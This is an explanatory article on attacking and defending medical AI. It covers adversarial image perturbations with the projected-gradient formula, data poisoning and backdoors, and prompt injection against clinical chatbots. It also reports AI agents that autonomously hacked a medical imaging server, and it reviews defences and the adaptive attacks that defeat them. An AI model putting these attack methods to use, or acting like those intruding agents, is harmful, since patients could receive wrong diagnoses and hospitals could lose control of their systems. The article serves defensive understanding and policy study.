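# Attack-resistant medical AI: how to design it, who is accountable for defending it, and what defence costs

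## What is an attack on a medical AI system, and who would mount one?

An attack on a medical AI system is a deliberate act to make it give a wrong or harmful output. Medical AI is software trained on data, rather than programmed with hand-written rules, to help with diagnosis, treatment, record-keeping or payment. Hospitals use it to flag urgent scans, doctors use it to look up treatments, and insurers use it to decide which claims to pay. Like all software, it also makes mistakes without being attacked. It is unusually easy to steer, because a person who controls a small part of what goes into a model can sometimes control its output.

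Attacks differ from ordinary errors in being deliberate, and the output alone often won't show the difference. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT played down months of worsening symptoms and advised staying at home in a recliner, and that this contributed to a near-fatal blood clot in the lung, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health*. If so, that was an error, since nobody had tampered with the system. In a staged attack a few months later, the security firm Eclypsium altered the memory of a machine running an AI model, and the model then gave similar advice, telling a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital, according to Scripps News in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

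### One chest scan, from scanner to bill

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath and has a chest CT scan. The scanner sends the images over the hospital network to the image archive, a server that stores every scan and passes copies to the programs and people who need them. Interference can begin at this stage. Whoever operates the scanner chooses the position and settings, and anyone who can write to the archive, or to the network between the scanner and the archive, can change the pixels afterwards.

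A triage model then takes a copy of the scan from the archive and checks it for emergencies. Many hospitals now do this routinely. Aidoc (2025), a company that sells such software, describes a system that flags urgent abnormalities moments after a scan ends, and says its platform has analysed more than 100 million patient cases. The model learned from labelled scans, so somebody who tampered with those scans months earlier, at another institution, could have affected this patient's result. The computer that runs the model is another weak point, as Eclypsium's demonstration showed.

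Next a radiologist reads the images, perhaps with the model's flag in view, and writes a report. The treating doctor may ask a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) to summarise that report and the patient's older notes. Those notes come from other clinics, referral letters and the patient, and someone could have planted text in any of them. The radiologist and the doctor are the people on this route best placed to catch a wrong output, if something makes them doubt it.

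In the last step, the hospital's billing office translates the visit into standard billing codes and sends them to the insurer. The insurer's software, which helps decide whether to pay, receives only what the billing office writes.

### Altered inputs, poisoned data, planted instructions

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often in a way people can't see, so that a model misreads it. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in the journal Science, trace the formal study of the idea to 2004 and to the tricks spammers used to get past spam filters. The best-known examples are images with a faint layer of computed noise, such as a photograph of a harmless mole that they altered so that a classifier labelled it malignant. This noise is found by searching for the change that most disturbs the model, and it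 would almost never arise by accident. Simpler changes can also work, such as rotating an image to a particular angle or replacing a word in a written note with a synonym.

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated items in the data from which a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Veneno digital* (Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 manipulated images can be enough for poisoning, even in a collection of millions.

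In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a language model will read it, to make the model follow it as an instruction. Language models receive instructions and other text in the same input, so a sentence in a referral letter can act as a command. Researchers in Korea used prompt injection to get unsafe medical advice from commercial models in more than 94 percent of test conversations, according to *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026).

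Whether an attack matters in a given hospital depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, an intruder in the image archive wants a wrong diagnosis and can rewrite stored pixels. A dermatologist wants an insurer to pay for removing a mole, knows which pictures the insurer has accepted before, and can hold the camera at any angle. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that hospitals compute a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that an investigator could later tell whether anyone had changed it. This would reveal the intruder's changes but not the dermatologist's manipulation, which happens before the picture is taken.

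A threat model also helps in interpreting laboratory results. Eclypsium's attack took less than a minute, but it generally worked only if the attacker was on a network with access to particular management components and certain security settings were off. Nvidia, which made the hardware, responded that strong memory protections block the attack. A hospital with those protections on faces a much smaller risk than the attack's speed suggests, but it can't know its risk without checking whether they are on.

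### The parties, and what each might answer for

Several parties are involved in the scan or its bill. The model supplier provides the general-purpose model that others build on. The developer builds and sells the medical product. The deployer is the hospital, clinic, insurer or service that uses the product. The clinician acts on the output, and the result affects the patient. The insurer pays and often runs its own models, which makes it a deployer too. The regulator decides what companies may sell and on what terms. In the United States, the regulator for diagnostic devices is chiefly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

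One company can have several roles. OpenAI supplies general models, sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospital groups such as HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai, and offers ChatGPT Health directly to the public, with no hospital or doctor in between. Becker's Hospital Review describes the resulting disputes, in which patients, families and Florida's attorney general are suing and a coalition of states is demanding documents. The company replies that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never substitute for one. These disputes concern ordinary errors. An attack adds another party, the attacker, who may never be found and sued.

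The party accountable for preventing a harm must take steps to prevent it, show what it did, and bear consequences if it failed. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is one part of accountability. Suppose someone alters a chest scan in a hospital's archive and the triage model misses a clot. If a court orders the hospital to pay the patient, that is liability. Accountability also covers what the hospital did beforehand to limit who could change stored images, whether it can produce the logs, and whether a regulator can make it do better. These questions still apply if a doctor catches the error in time and nobody has any damages to claim.

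### Motives

Finlayson and colleagues write mostly about insiders with a financial motive, rather than outsiders breaking in. American doctors and hospitals earn more when insurers accept more claims, or more expensive ones, while insurers gain by paying less. Insurers therefore screen claims with automated fraud detectors, and providers shape their claims to get through. Some of this is plain fraud, an industry the article puts at $250 billion. Some is upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service related to the one performed. And some is hard to call wrong, because every code on the claim is true. For example, the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors on its website to enter component diseases such as high blood pressure for patients with obesity, rather than the code for metabolic syndrome, because insurers would probably refuse a claim with that code.

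None of this needed AI, but the argument is that the same people, with the same incentives, will do the same to whatever software reviews their claims. They could also use software of their own to search for the combinations of codes that pay best. Finlayson and colleagues sketch how this might escalate. An insurer refuses to pay for removing a mole unless a melanoma classifier flags it as suspicious. Fraudsters send in pictures of other patients' moles. The insurer starts checking that each picture belongs to the right patient, so the fraudsters submit the right patient's picture with invisible alterations.

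Other motives are more sympathetic. Insurers have used risk scores to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a doctor who is convinced a patient badly needs the drug might learn which phrases in the record secure approval. Companies could gain more by manipulating drug trials. The FDA has shown interest in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment worked. If it allows this, a company could tamper with post-treatment images to get the result it wants, possibly telling itself that it was only correcting a borderline trial of a useful drug.

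In each of these cases the attacker is a user of the algorithm, so a login screen that keeps strangers out doesn't stop them. The billing office has a login, and its job includes sending data to the insurer's model. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, suggests asking of any system whether the people who run the model and the people who supply its data want different things. For the chest scan, the answer depends on the stage. The hospital both runs the triage model and supplies its images, and it wants the clot found. At the billing stage, the sender profits from one answer and the model's owner from another. By that test, the billing model is the most exposed to its own users, while the triage model is more at risk from outsiders.

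Technology has widened the range of outside attackers since 2019. Competitors may want a product's secrets. Saboteurs may want to hurt patients or discredit a hospital, and Vega Barbas and colleagues warn that a poisoned model can fail for one chosen group of people while working normally for everyone else. Extortion gangs already use open-source AI tools to break into networks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). A gang could also threaten a hospital by claiming to have corrupted a diagnostic model, which the hospital could not quickly check, though this is conjecture. Patients seeking drugs can change only what they say and upload, but that may be enough where a chatbot takes the medical history or where software itself renews prescriptions, as in a pilot in Utah.

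False records can also enter the system for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In January 2026 Epic, a maker of electronic health records, and several healthcare providers sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects record systems, and some of its clients. Epic alleges that the clients posed as care providers to obtain and sell patient records, and that they put clinically useless documents into the shared networks to appear to be treating people. Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing, and one defendant has admitted improper record sharing and settled, as TechTarget reported in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*. If the allegation is true, a model that summarises shared records could take in these documents even though nobody planted them with that model in mind.

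### How large a worry is it?

In an FAQ written to keep readers from taking the Science article out of context, Finlayson said such attacks were "nowhere close" to being the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine. Finlayson was more concerned about models being used on patients unlike those they were trained on, models relying on accidental patterns instead of signs of disease, discriminatory bias and overdiagnosis. The reason for publishing the article was that people investing heavily in AI at hospitals and insurers generally had not heard of adversarial examples. Attacks on imaging systems were hypothetical, because no insurer or regulator seemed to be using image-reading software for approvals. Finlayson also thought hackers were unlikely to hurt patients through diagnostic software, since people had known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and hardly anyone had been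 motivated to do it.

The ranking still looks right, and it is consistent with the lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice, all of which concern systems that nobody had tampered with. The pacemaker comparison holds up less well because it assumes that an attack takes a skilled person with a grudge against a patient. Since then, the skill has become easy to acquire, and intruders can reach medical software while looking for something else.

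### The record up to December 2026

In September 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one) spent about 48 hours trying to break into servers at universities in East Asia. Their operator had given them a list of addresses and the goal of gaining control. The agents worked on one database for about 16 hours and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, both without success. Then they found a previously unreported flaw in a medical imaging program. According to Help Net Security, they went from first mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and they took full control in a later session. Amazon, whose security team uncovered the campaign, links it to China with moderate confidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*.

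The program was MONAI Label, which research teams use to label medical images and train models. It requires no password by default, as Infobae noted in *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026). Its maintainers fixed the source code in October but had not released a version with the fix by 22 November. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities, and NewsBreak reposted the notice as *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*.

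This was a real intrusion but not an attack on a medical AI system, because the agents were seeking servers and nobody has reported an altered diagnosis or stolen patient images. It still matters because they reached a machine on which researchers label scans. Anyone who fully controls such a machine could change the labels, which would be data poisoning.

The closest thing to attacks on a live clinical product is the conduct alleged in three lawsuits that OpenEvidence, whose AI answers medical questions for health professionals, brought against competitors in 2025. OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of posing as a medical provider in Florida and carrying out dozens of prompt injections to learn how the product worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). It accused executives of Doximity of impersonating physicians for the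 same purpose. Pathway argued that it had obtained nothing and was doing ordinary competitive benchmarking, according to *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

A judge let OpenEvidence's computer-fraud and contract claims against Doximity go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims for false advertising and defamation (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Doximity advance dispute over AI platform access*). The third defendant, Veracity Health, had agreed to settle by the end of October 2025, and the other parties reported a settlement in principle in October 2026 (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). A trial is therefore unlikely to establish what happened. Even by OpenEvidence's account, the target was company secrets and no patient received a wrong answer.

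Besides these cases, there are many laboratory demonstrations and at least one unusual court case. In August 2026, a Connecticut judge imposed sanctions over a prompt injection aimed at the court in a lawsuit involving a weight-loss surgery group. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, believe this is the first such ruling in the United States. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately making a clinical model give a patient a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

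That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because attacks can go undetected. Amazon reconstructed the September campaign only because the attacker had left a server open on the internet with no password. Vega Barbas and colleagues argue that standard quality checks miss a well-made poisoning attack, and that privacy law restricts the comparison of patients across hospitals that might reveal one. When a chatbot's advice causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform", according to a paper by Binghamton University researchers that CBS News quoted in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Many diagnoses are also uncertain to begin with, so an attack that slightly alters a borderline case looks like ordinary uncertainty.

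The lack of public cases is better evidence about some attackers than others. Extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid, so the lack of cases is some evidence that their attacks are rare, even allowing for hospitals that pay quietly. A billing office that has learned which codes satisfy an insurer's model has no reason to tell anyone, and the insurer sees only claims that look right.

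## How can models that read scans and signals be made harder to fool?

The triage model in the chest-scan example receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness at each point. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for medical image models, has 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The trained model is sensitive to every one of them, so a slight increase in a number can raise or lower the score for "disease". An attacker who knows these sensitivities can change each number by an invisible amount in whichever direction moves the score the way they want. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up because all 150,528 changes push the score the same way.

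Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all 150,528 numbers in the image mattered equally, coordinated nudges would move the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as typical random ones. A model can therefore cope well with grainy images and still be fooled by a change nobody can see. A hospital that tests only with ordinary images, whether of good or poor quality, will not find this weakness.

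Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give the standard explanation for why these models can be fooled, which is that deep networks are complicated overall but behave almost like weighted sums when the input changes only slightly. They add that the weakness doesn't come from incomplete training, and that a change made to fool one model will often fool another. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, favour a different but compatible explanation, based on statistical patterns in medical data that mean nothing to a person but tend to go with particular diagnoses. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a model learns these patterns as readily as the signs a cardiologist would use, and an attacker can disturb them without changing anything a cardiologist would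 notice.

### The early experiments

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues first circulated their technical companion to the Science article in 2018. They built three classifiers, similar to the best at the time, to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each started from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs.

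They then attacked the models under two assumptions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only a similar model and uses it to prepare altered images that may also fool the target. They tried both invisible changes and a visible patch computed to work on any image. As a control, they used a patch cut from an ordinary picture. The models' accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

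| Images | Eye | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

These were yes-or-no questions, so an accuracy of 0 percent is much worse than guessing and means the attacker was choosing the answer. The models' average confidence was also 100 percent in the white-box tests.

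The black-box attacker in that study knew a great deal, because the sister model shared the target's design and training images. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) measured what happens when the attacker knows less. The researchers used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides, and allowed changes of about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, which looked subtle to them (they did not ask clinicians). They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the attacker has reversed the ranking.

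On the retinal photographs, the attack worked best when both models had been pretrained on the same everyday photographs, and the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00. When both had been trained from scratch, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Using different training images weakened the attack further, so the AUC fell only to 0.56, and an attacker with a different model design and half as many images lowered it only to 0.80. On the lymph-node slides, however, pretraining on photographs made the attack weaker. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the attacker's changes randomly across each image, and at the strength they used, the AUC hardly changed.

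They concluded that developers of systems at risk should avoid relying only on standard components and public data, and should keep the design private while still publishing how they evaluated the product. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, are more sceptical of secrecy because an attacker can often buy the product and extract the model from it. Both are probably right about different attackers. The 2021 figures are fairly good evidence that secrecy slows down an outsider, but it gives much less protection against a competitor or fraud ring that can buy the product. A developer who builds on a public model also has little to keep secret.

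### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answer each time. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for an image, y for its correct answer and δ for the attacker's change. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that alter no pixel by more than a limit ε. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner part (max) represents the attacker, who looks for the change that makes the model most wrong. The outer part (min) represents the developer, who adjusts the model to minimise the average loss on those worst cases.

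Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so developers approximate it by repeating a small step, called projected gradient descent:

new δ = Π( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, the sensitivities described above. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, up or down, and α is the size of the step. Π then brings any pixel that has changed by more than the limit ε back to that limit. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues used 20 such steps to make their invisible changes, so the defence is to train models on the same kind of attack that had fooled them.

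Adversarial training has shown encouraging results in newer vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model on about 71,000 medical images with questions, across eight kinds of imaging, and tested it on a further 17,700. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 95 percent of questions correctly, but only 26 percent under a projected-gradient attack on the images. After adversarial training, it scored 93 percent on clean images and 82 percent under attack. A version that wrote out its reasoning first scored 84 percent under attack.

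The untuned model scored 78 percent on clean images and 60 percent under attack, so ordinary medical fine-tuning made it far more accurate but also far easier to fool. A buyer who compares products on clean accuracy alone could choose the more fragile one.

The loss of clean accuracy from the defence varies a lot. Pramana and colleagues lost a little under three points. On electrocardiograms, Wiedeman and Wang lost almost nothing with single-channel recordings, but with 12-channel recordings clean accuracy fell from 80 to 58 percent, which few cardiologists would accept. They suspect that bigger inputs need much bigger networks to be both accurate and robust. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that on skin images adversarial training cut successful attacks by 58 percent and clean accuracy by 12 percent. Those figures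 deserve little weight because the experiment used a tool for poisoning training data, a different attack from the one these defences address.

The main weakness of adversarial training is that the model learns to resist the attacks it has seen and may not resist others. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, a 2022 study of tissue slides, concluded that the method requires knowing precisely what type of attack to expect. Pramana and colleagues tested only projected-gradient changes to the image, not other types of attack, changes to the question, or attacks on the model's reasoning, so 84 percent is best read as an upper estimate.

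A related kind of training teaches models to resist misleading cues instead of altered pixels. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) describes medical vision-language models given an extra round of fine-tuning against misleading or flattering hints. These models beat versions without it on all the adversarial tests and scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks. The training examples came from FracAtlas, a collection of bone X-rays, but the benefit carried over to other specialties and kinds of image. These results are encouraging, but they aren't evidence that the models would withstand computed noise.

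### Choice of architecture

If some network designs were naturally harder to fool, developers could get robustness with almost no extra work. The 2022 pathology study made the strongest case that some are. It compared convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels, with vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. The two were about equally accurate on clean slides, but the transformers were "orders of magnitude more robust" to both white-box and black-box attacks. The study recommended using transformers for any large-scale rollout in pathology.

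Pathology has since moved to transformers. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, from June 2026, studies attacks on the large general-purpose models, mostly vision transformers, that now underlie much pathology software. A universal attack uses one pattern for many images, and a transferable one carries over from model to model, so an attacker would not have to start afresh for each slide or hospital. The paper notes that attackers can exploit the long-range connections that make transformers useful. *AMGAA*, another 2026 paper, calls it "controversial" whether transformers are consistently more robust than convolutional networks, and cites work in which they did worse against attacks on individual patches. The 2022 result held for the attacks in that study, but it is no longer a good reason to skip other defences.

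Smaller design choices have not reliably helped either. Bortsova and colleagues compared two popular convolutional designs and could not conclude that either was more robust, because the ranking changed with the kind of image and how training began.

Models that reason at length before answering seem somewhat harder to fool. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used public models to create altered images, then tested them on six vision-language models. They scored each attack from 0 to 1, with higher scores for attacks that damaged the answer more and changed the image less. The attack scored 0.67 on InternVL, a general open model, but only 0.34 on MedVLM-R1, a medical reasoning model, and 0.41 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. The SafeMed-R1 experiments compared versions of the same underlying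 model, and without adversarial training, accuracy under attack collapsed to 25 percent with reasoning and 26 percent without it.

### Certified defence by randomised smoothing

The results so far depend on which attacks the researchers ran. A certified defence provides a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output, whatever method the attacker uses. The usual technique is randomised smoothing, in which the system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

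The guarantee follows from how slowly the vote can shift. Let p be the probability that the model gives its commonest answer on a noisy copy, and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of the noise. Measure the attacker's change by its distance d, which means squaring the change to every value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A change of distance d can lower p at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal, runs the other way, from a share to a point on the curve. The winning answer is safe as long as its probability stays above one half. It reaches one half when d equals

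R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and R is the certified radius. Pramana and colleagues give a slightly more general version, adapted from a 2019 proof by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

If σ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 99 percent of the noisy copies get the same answer, then R is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by the same amount t covers a distance of 388 × t. The guarantee holds only for t up to 0.58 / 388 = 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one grey level in 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Alternatively, it would cover a change of one full grey level in about 15 percent of the values. Bortsova and colleagues allowed changes of 2.5 levels in every value.

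The noise is large by comparison. A σ of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, enough to bury a faint lung nodule. Raising σ widens the radius if p stays the same, but it also makes the model's task harder, which lowers p and narrows the radius again. The system can only estimate p from repeated runs, and to be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.99, it needs 688 runs that all agree. Pramana and colleagues include smoothing in their design but report no certified results, and they call scaling it to realistic medical workloads an open problem.

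A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a model that called every scan healthy would have a perfect certification rate. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. With one image-encoding component, they could certify at least 98 percent of the answers on two datasets, but accuracy was exactly 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. A hospital that receives a certification rate should ask for the accuracy on the same images before relying on it.

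### Detectors and input cleaning

Another approach leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and screens its inputs with a detector, a second model trained to tell altered images from clean ones. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained five detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. An attack had cut the accuracy of their cancer classifier from 75 to 26 percent on CT and from 92 to 8 percent on MRI. The best detector told altered from clean images with 100 percent accuracy on CT and mammograms and 90 percent on MRI. The weakest was 67 percent accurate on mammograms.

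They then compared detection with adversarial training on a mix of half clean and half altered images, where the undefended classifier got about 50 percent right. On mammograms, the detector raised this to 76 percent and adversarial training to 67. On MRI, adversarial training did better, with 88 percent against the detector's 74. Using both together scored between the two on mammograms and MRI, so combining defences doesn't necessarily combine their benefits. The detector's score also excludes the altered images it catches. In a hospital, a person would still have to read those scans, causing a delay instead of a wrong answer.

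The detectors missed many of the smallest changes. Joel and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because very small changes are also less likely to alter the diagnosis. The bigger limitation is that their attacker tried to fool only the classifier and did not try to evade the detector.

Input cleaning tries to remove the attacker's changes before the model sees the image, for example by compressing the image or adding random noise. Ghosh and colleagues tried added noise and a compression-based cleaner, which weakened the attack, though much of it still got through. Their measure of how far the diagnosis had gone wrong fell from 0.75 to about 0.5 on one general model and from 0.68 to about 0.3 on a medical model.

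### Ensembles of dissimilar networks

Networks trained on the same data tend to have the same weaknesses, so an attack on one often works on all of them. This limits the protection gained by having several networks vote. Wiedeman and Wang tried to make the networks in a group differ from one another. They used two public collections of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. One has a single channel and four possible answers, and the other has 12 channels and nine answers.

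Two methods made the networks dissimilar. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training whenever a simple formula could predict one network's internal features from another's. Fourier partitioning feeds each network a different band of frequencies from the signal. The attacks included smoothed ones, because ordinary projected-gradient attacks leave square-edged artefacts that a heart would not produce.

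The dissimilar ensemble was barely more accurate under attack than an ordinary one. On the single-channel recordings, a medium-strength attack cut the ordinary ensemble's accuracy from 84 to 3 percent and that of the dissimilar ensemble (with both methods) from 86 to 6 percent. Adversarial training did far better, with 53 percent accuracy under attack. But the dissimilar ensemble was better at flagging its own errors. Averaged over possible cut-offs, it marked 68 percent of its wrong answers as uncertain, against 16 percent for the ordinary ensemble. Under a comparable attack on the 12-channel recordings, those figures were 65 and 27 percent, and the dissimilar ensemble lost no accuracy on unaltered recordings.

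A monitoring service can use an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which recordings to send to a person. Wiedeman and Wang simulated this by attacking half the recordings and assuming that clinicians would correctly read the ones the ensemble was least sure about. On the 12-channel data, the ensemble of dissimilar networks let through the fewest errors. The simulation is easier than a real ward, where clinicians also make mistakes and have limited time. The attack targeted every network in the ensemble, which is stricter than most tests, but it was designed only to cause wrong answers. A more thorough attacker would also try to make the networks agree on the wrong answer.

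### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can study nearly any of the defences above once it is on the market, and an adaptive attack is one designed with that knowledge. Many defences hide the slope that the attacker follows, for instance by adding a processing step that has no usable slope. The model is still vulnerable, and an attacker can often fool it by using a smoother approximation of that step to work out the attack.

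Levy and colleagues tested this on five defences for medical images published at respected conferences. They rebuilt each defence, confirmed that it resisted the attacks in its original paper, and then attacked it with methods designed to get around it, keeping the changes to the images as small as before. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Images | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Defended, original attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
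|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual internal activity | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Modified network layers | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial training plus detector | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training plus detector | Retina | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

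The detector in the top row went from catching almost everything to catching almost nothing. Levy and colleagues defeated the noise remover without access to the defended model, using copies they had trained themselves. The two defences that kept some accuracy were the modified layers and the combination of adversarial training with a detector. Their slopes were harder to compute, which slowed the attacker, but Levy and colleagues still considered both defeated.

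Some rows may not be reliable. Levy and colleagues replaced the original ensemble and modified-layer networks with others of similar size because the originals performed poorly on their data. The modified layers made the X-ray model easier to attack, and they suspect this is because of how the defence connects to a classifier. The original developers didn't answer their questions. But the detector and the noise remover were faithful copies, and they collapsed too.

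A year later, Joel and colleagues still cited the same chest X-ray detector as an effective method. Claims of robustness that rest only on standard attacks should count as untested, including most of the encouraging figures in this field. Levy and colleagues recommend that researchers attack their own defences and publish the results.

### Image tokenisers, the newest weak point

Many recent systems, including some vision-language models, first use a component called a tokeniser to convert the image into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as a language model breaks text into pieces. Several products can share one public tokeniser, so a weakness in it can affect all of them. Loughzali and colleagues tested four tokenisers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, and found that the damage from an attack depends on what the system does with the codes.

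Some systems turn the tokeniser's codes back into an image and classify that. An attacker who knew the correct diagnosis and had access to the classifier could reduce these systems' AUC to 0.013 or lower on all four tokenisers with a change of about one grey level. Systems that classify the codes directly held up fairly well against the same attack, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78. A different attack, which needed only the tokeniser's public files, left the rebuilt images usable but cut the AUC of direct classification on MedITok, a tokeniser made for medical images, from 0.919 to 0.239.

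MedITok had the best clean accuracy on that route and was the most fragile. UniTok, which has the same design but was trained on general images, fell only from 0.907 to 0.721. Together with the SafeMed-R1 result for ordinary fine-tuning, this suggests that medical specialisation can make a model easier to fool. However, two cases are too few to establish this, and the two tokenisers may differ in other ways.

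The attack also carried over to LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model that uses MedITok. When the attack changed images by about four grey levels, the model described advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant skin lesion benign. Only 1 percent of its answers remained correct. The attacker never saw the question and had no access to the language model. This part of the study used only 20 images from each of the three collections.

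Loughzali and colleagues then tested six defences against the attack on the public tokeniser files, again at about four grey levels. The MedITok results, given as AUC, show why they recommend none of the six as a complete defence.

| Defence | Classifying the rebuilt image | Classifying the codes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.697 | 0.104 |
| Random noise added to the pixels | 0.889 | 0.828 |
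| Smoothing inside the tokeniser | 0.719 | 0.105 |
| Retraining the encoder (image to codes) | 0.720 | 0.125 |
| Retraining the decoder (codes to image) | 0.869 | 0.104 |
| Retraining both | 0.870 | 0.125 |

The remaining defence, smoothing combined with a retrained encoder, did about as well on the codes as the retrained encoder alone. Adding noise to the pixels clearly worked best here and also worked on UniTok, but it barely helped the other two tokenisers. That test used an attack that didn't account for the noise. Smoothing failed completely against the attacker who knew the diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.000 on every tokeniser. This doesn't contradict its mathematical guarantee, which covers only changes within the certified radius, because an attacker can make larger ones.

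Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, did even more damage. The three retraining defences had scored between 0.858 and 0.996 on rebuilt images in ordinary testing, but adaptive attacks cut their scores to about 0 on three of the four tokenisers. On the fourth, FSQ, which uses simple rounding instead of a learned list of codes, they kept between 0.014 and 0.781, depending on the images and the defence, though FSQ had the lowest clean accuracy of the four. Retraining the encoder worked well (0.80 to 0.92) against the kind of attack used in training but failed against another kind, a weakness of adversarial training generally. The defence tests used only 128 images per dataset, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 0.9 to 0 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Nobody has yet tested these defences on LLaVA-Med.

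Loughzali and colleagues seem to overstate the risk that ordinary scanning, compression or transmission could produce the same tiny changes by accident. In their own control test, random changes of the same size altered three quarters of the codes but left LLaVA-Med's answers intact. The harm came from changes coordinated in one direction, which these ordinary processes are very unlikely to produce.

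### Forged scans and other gaps

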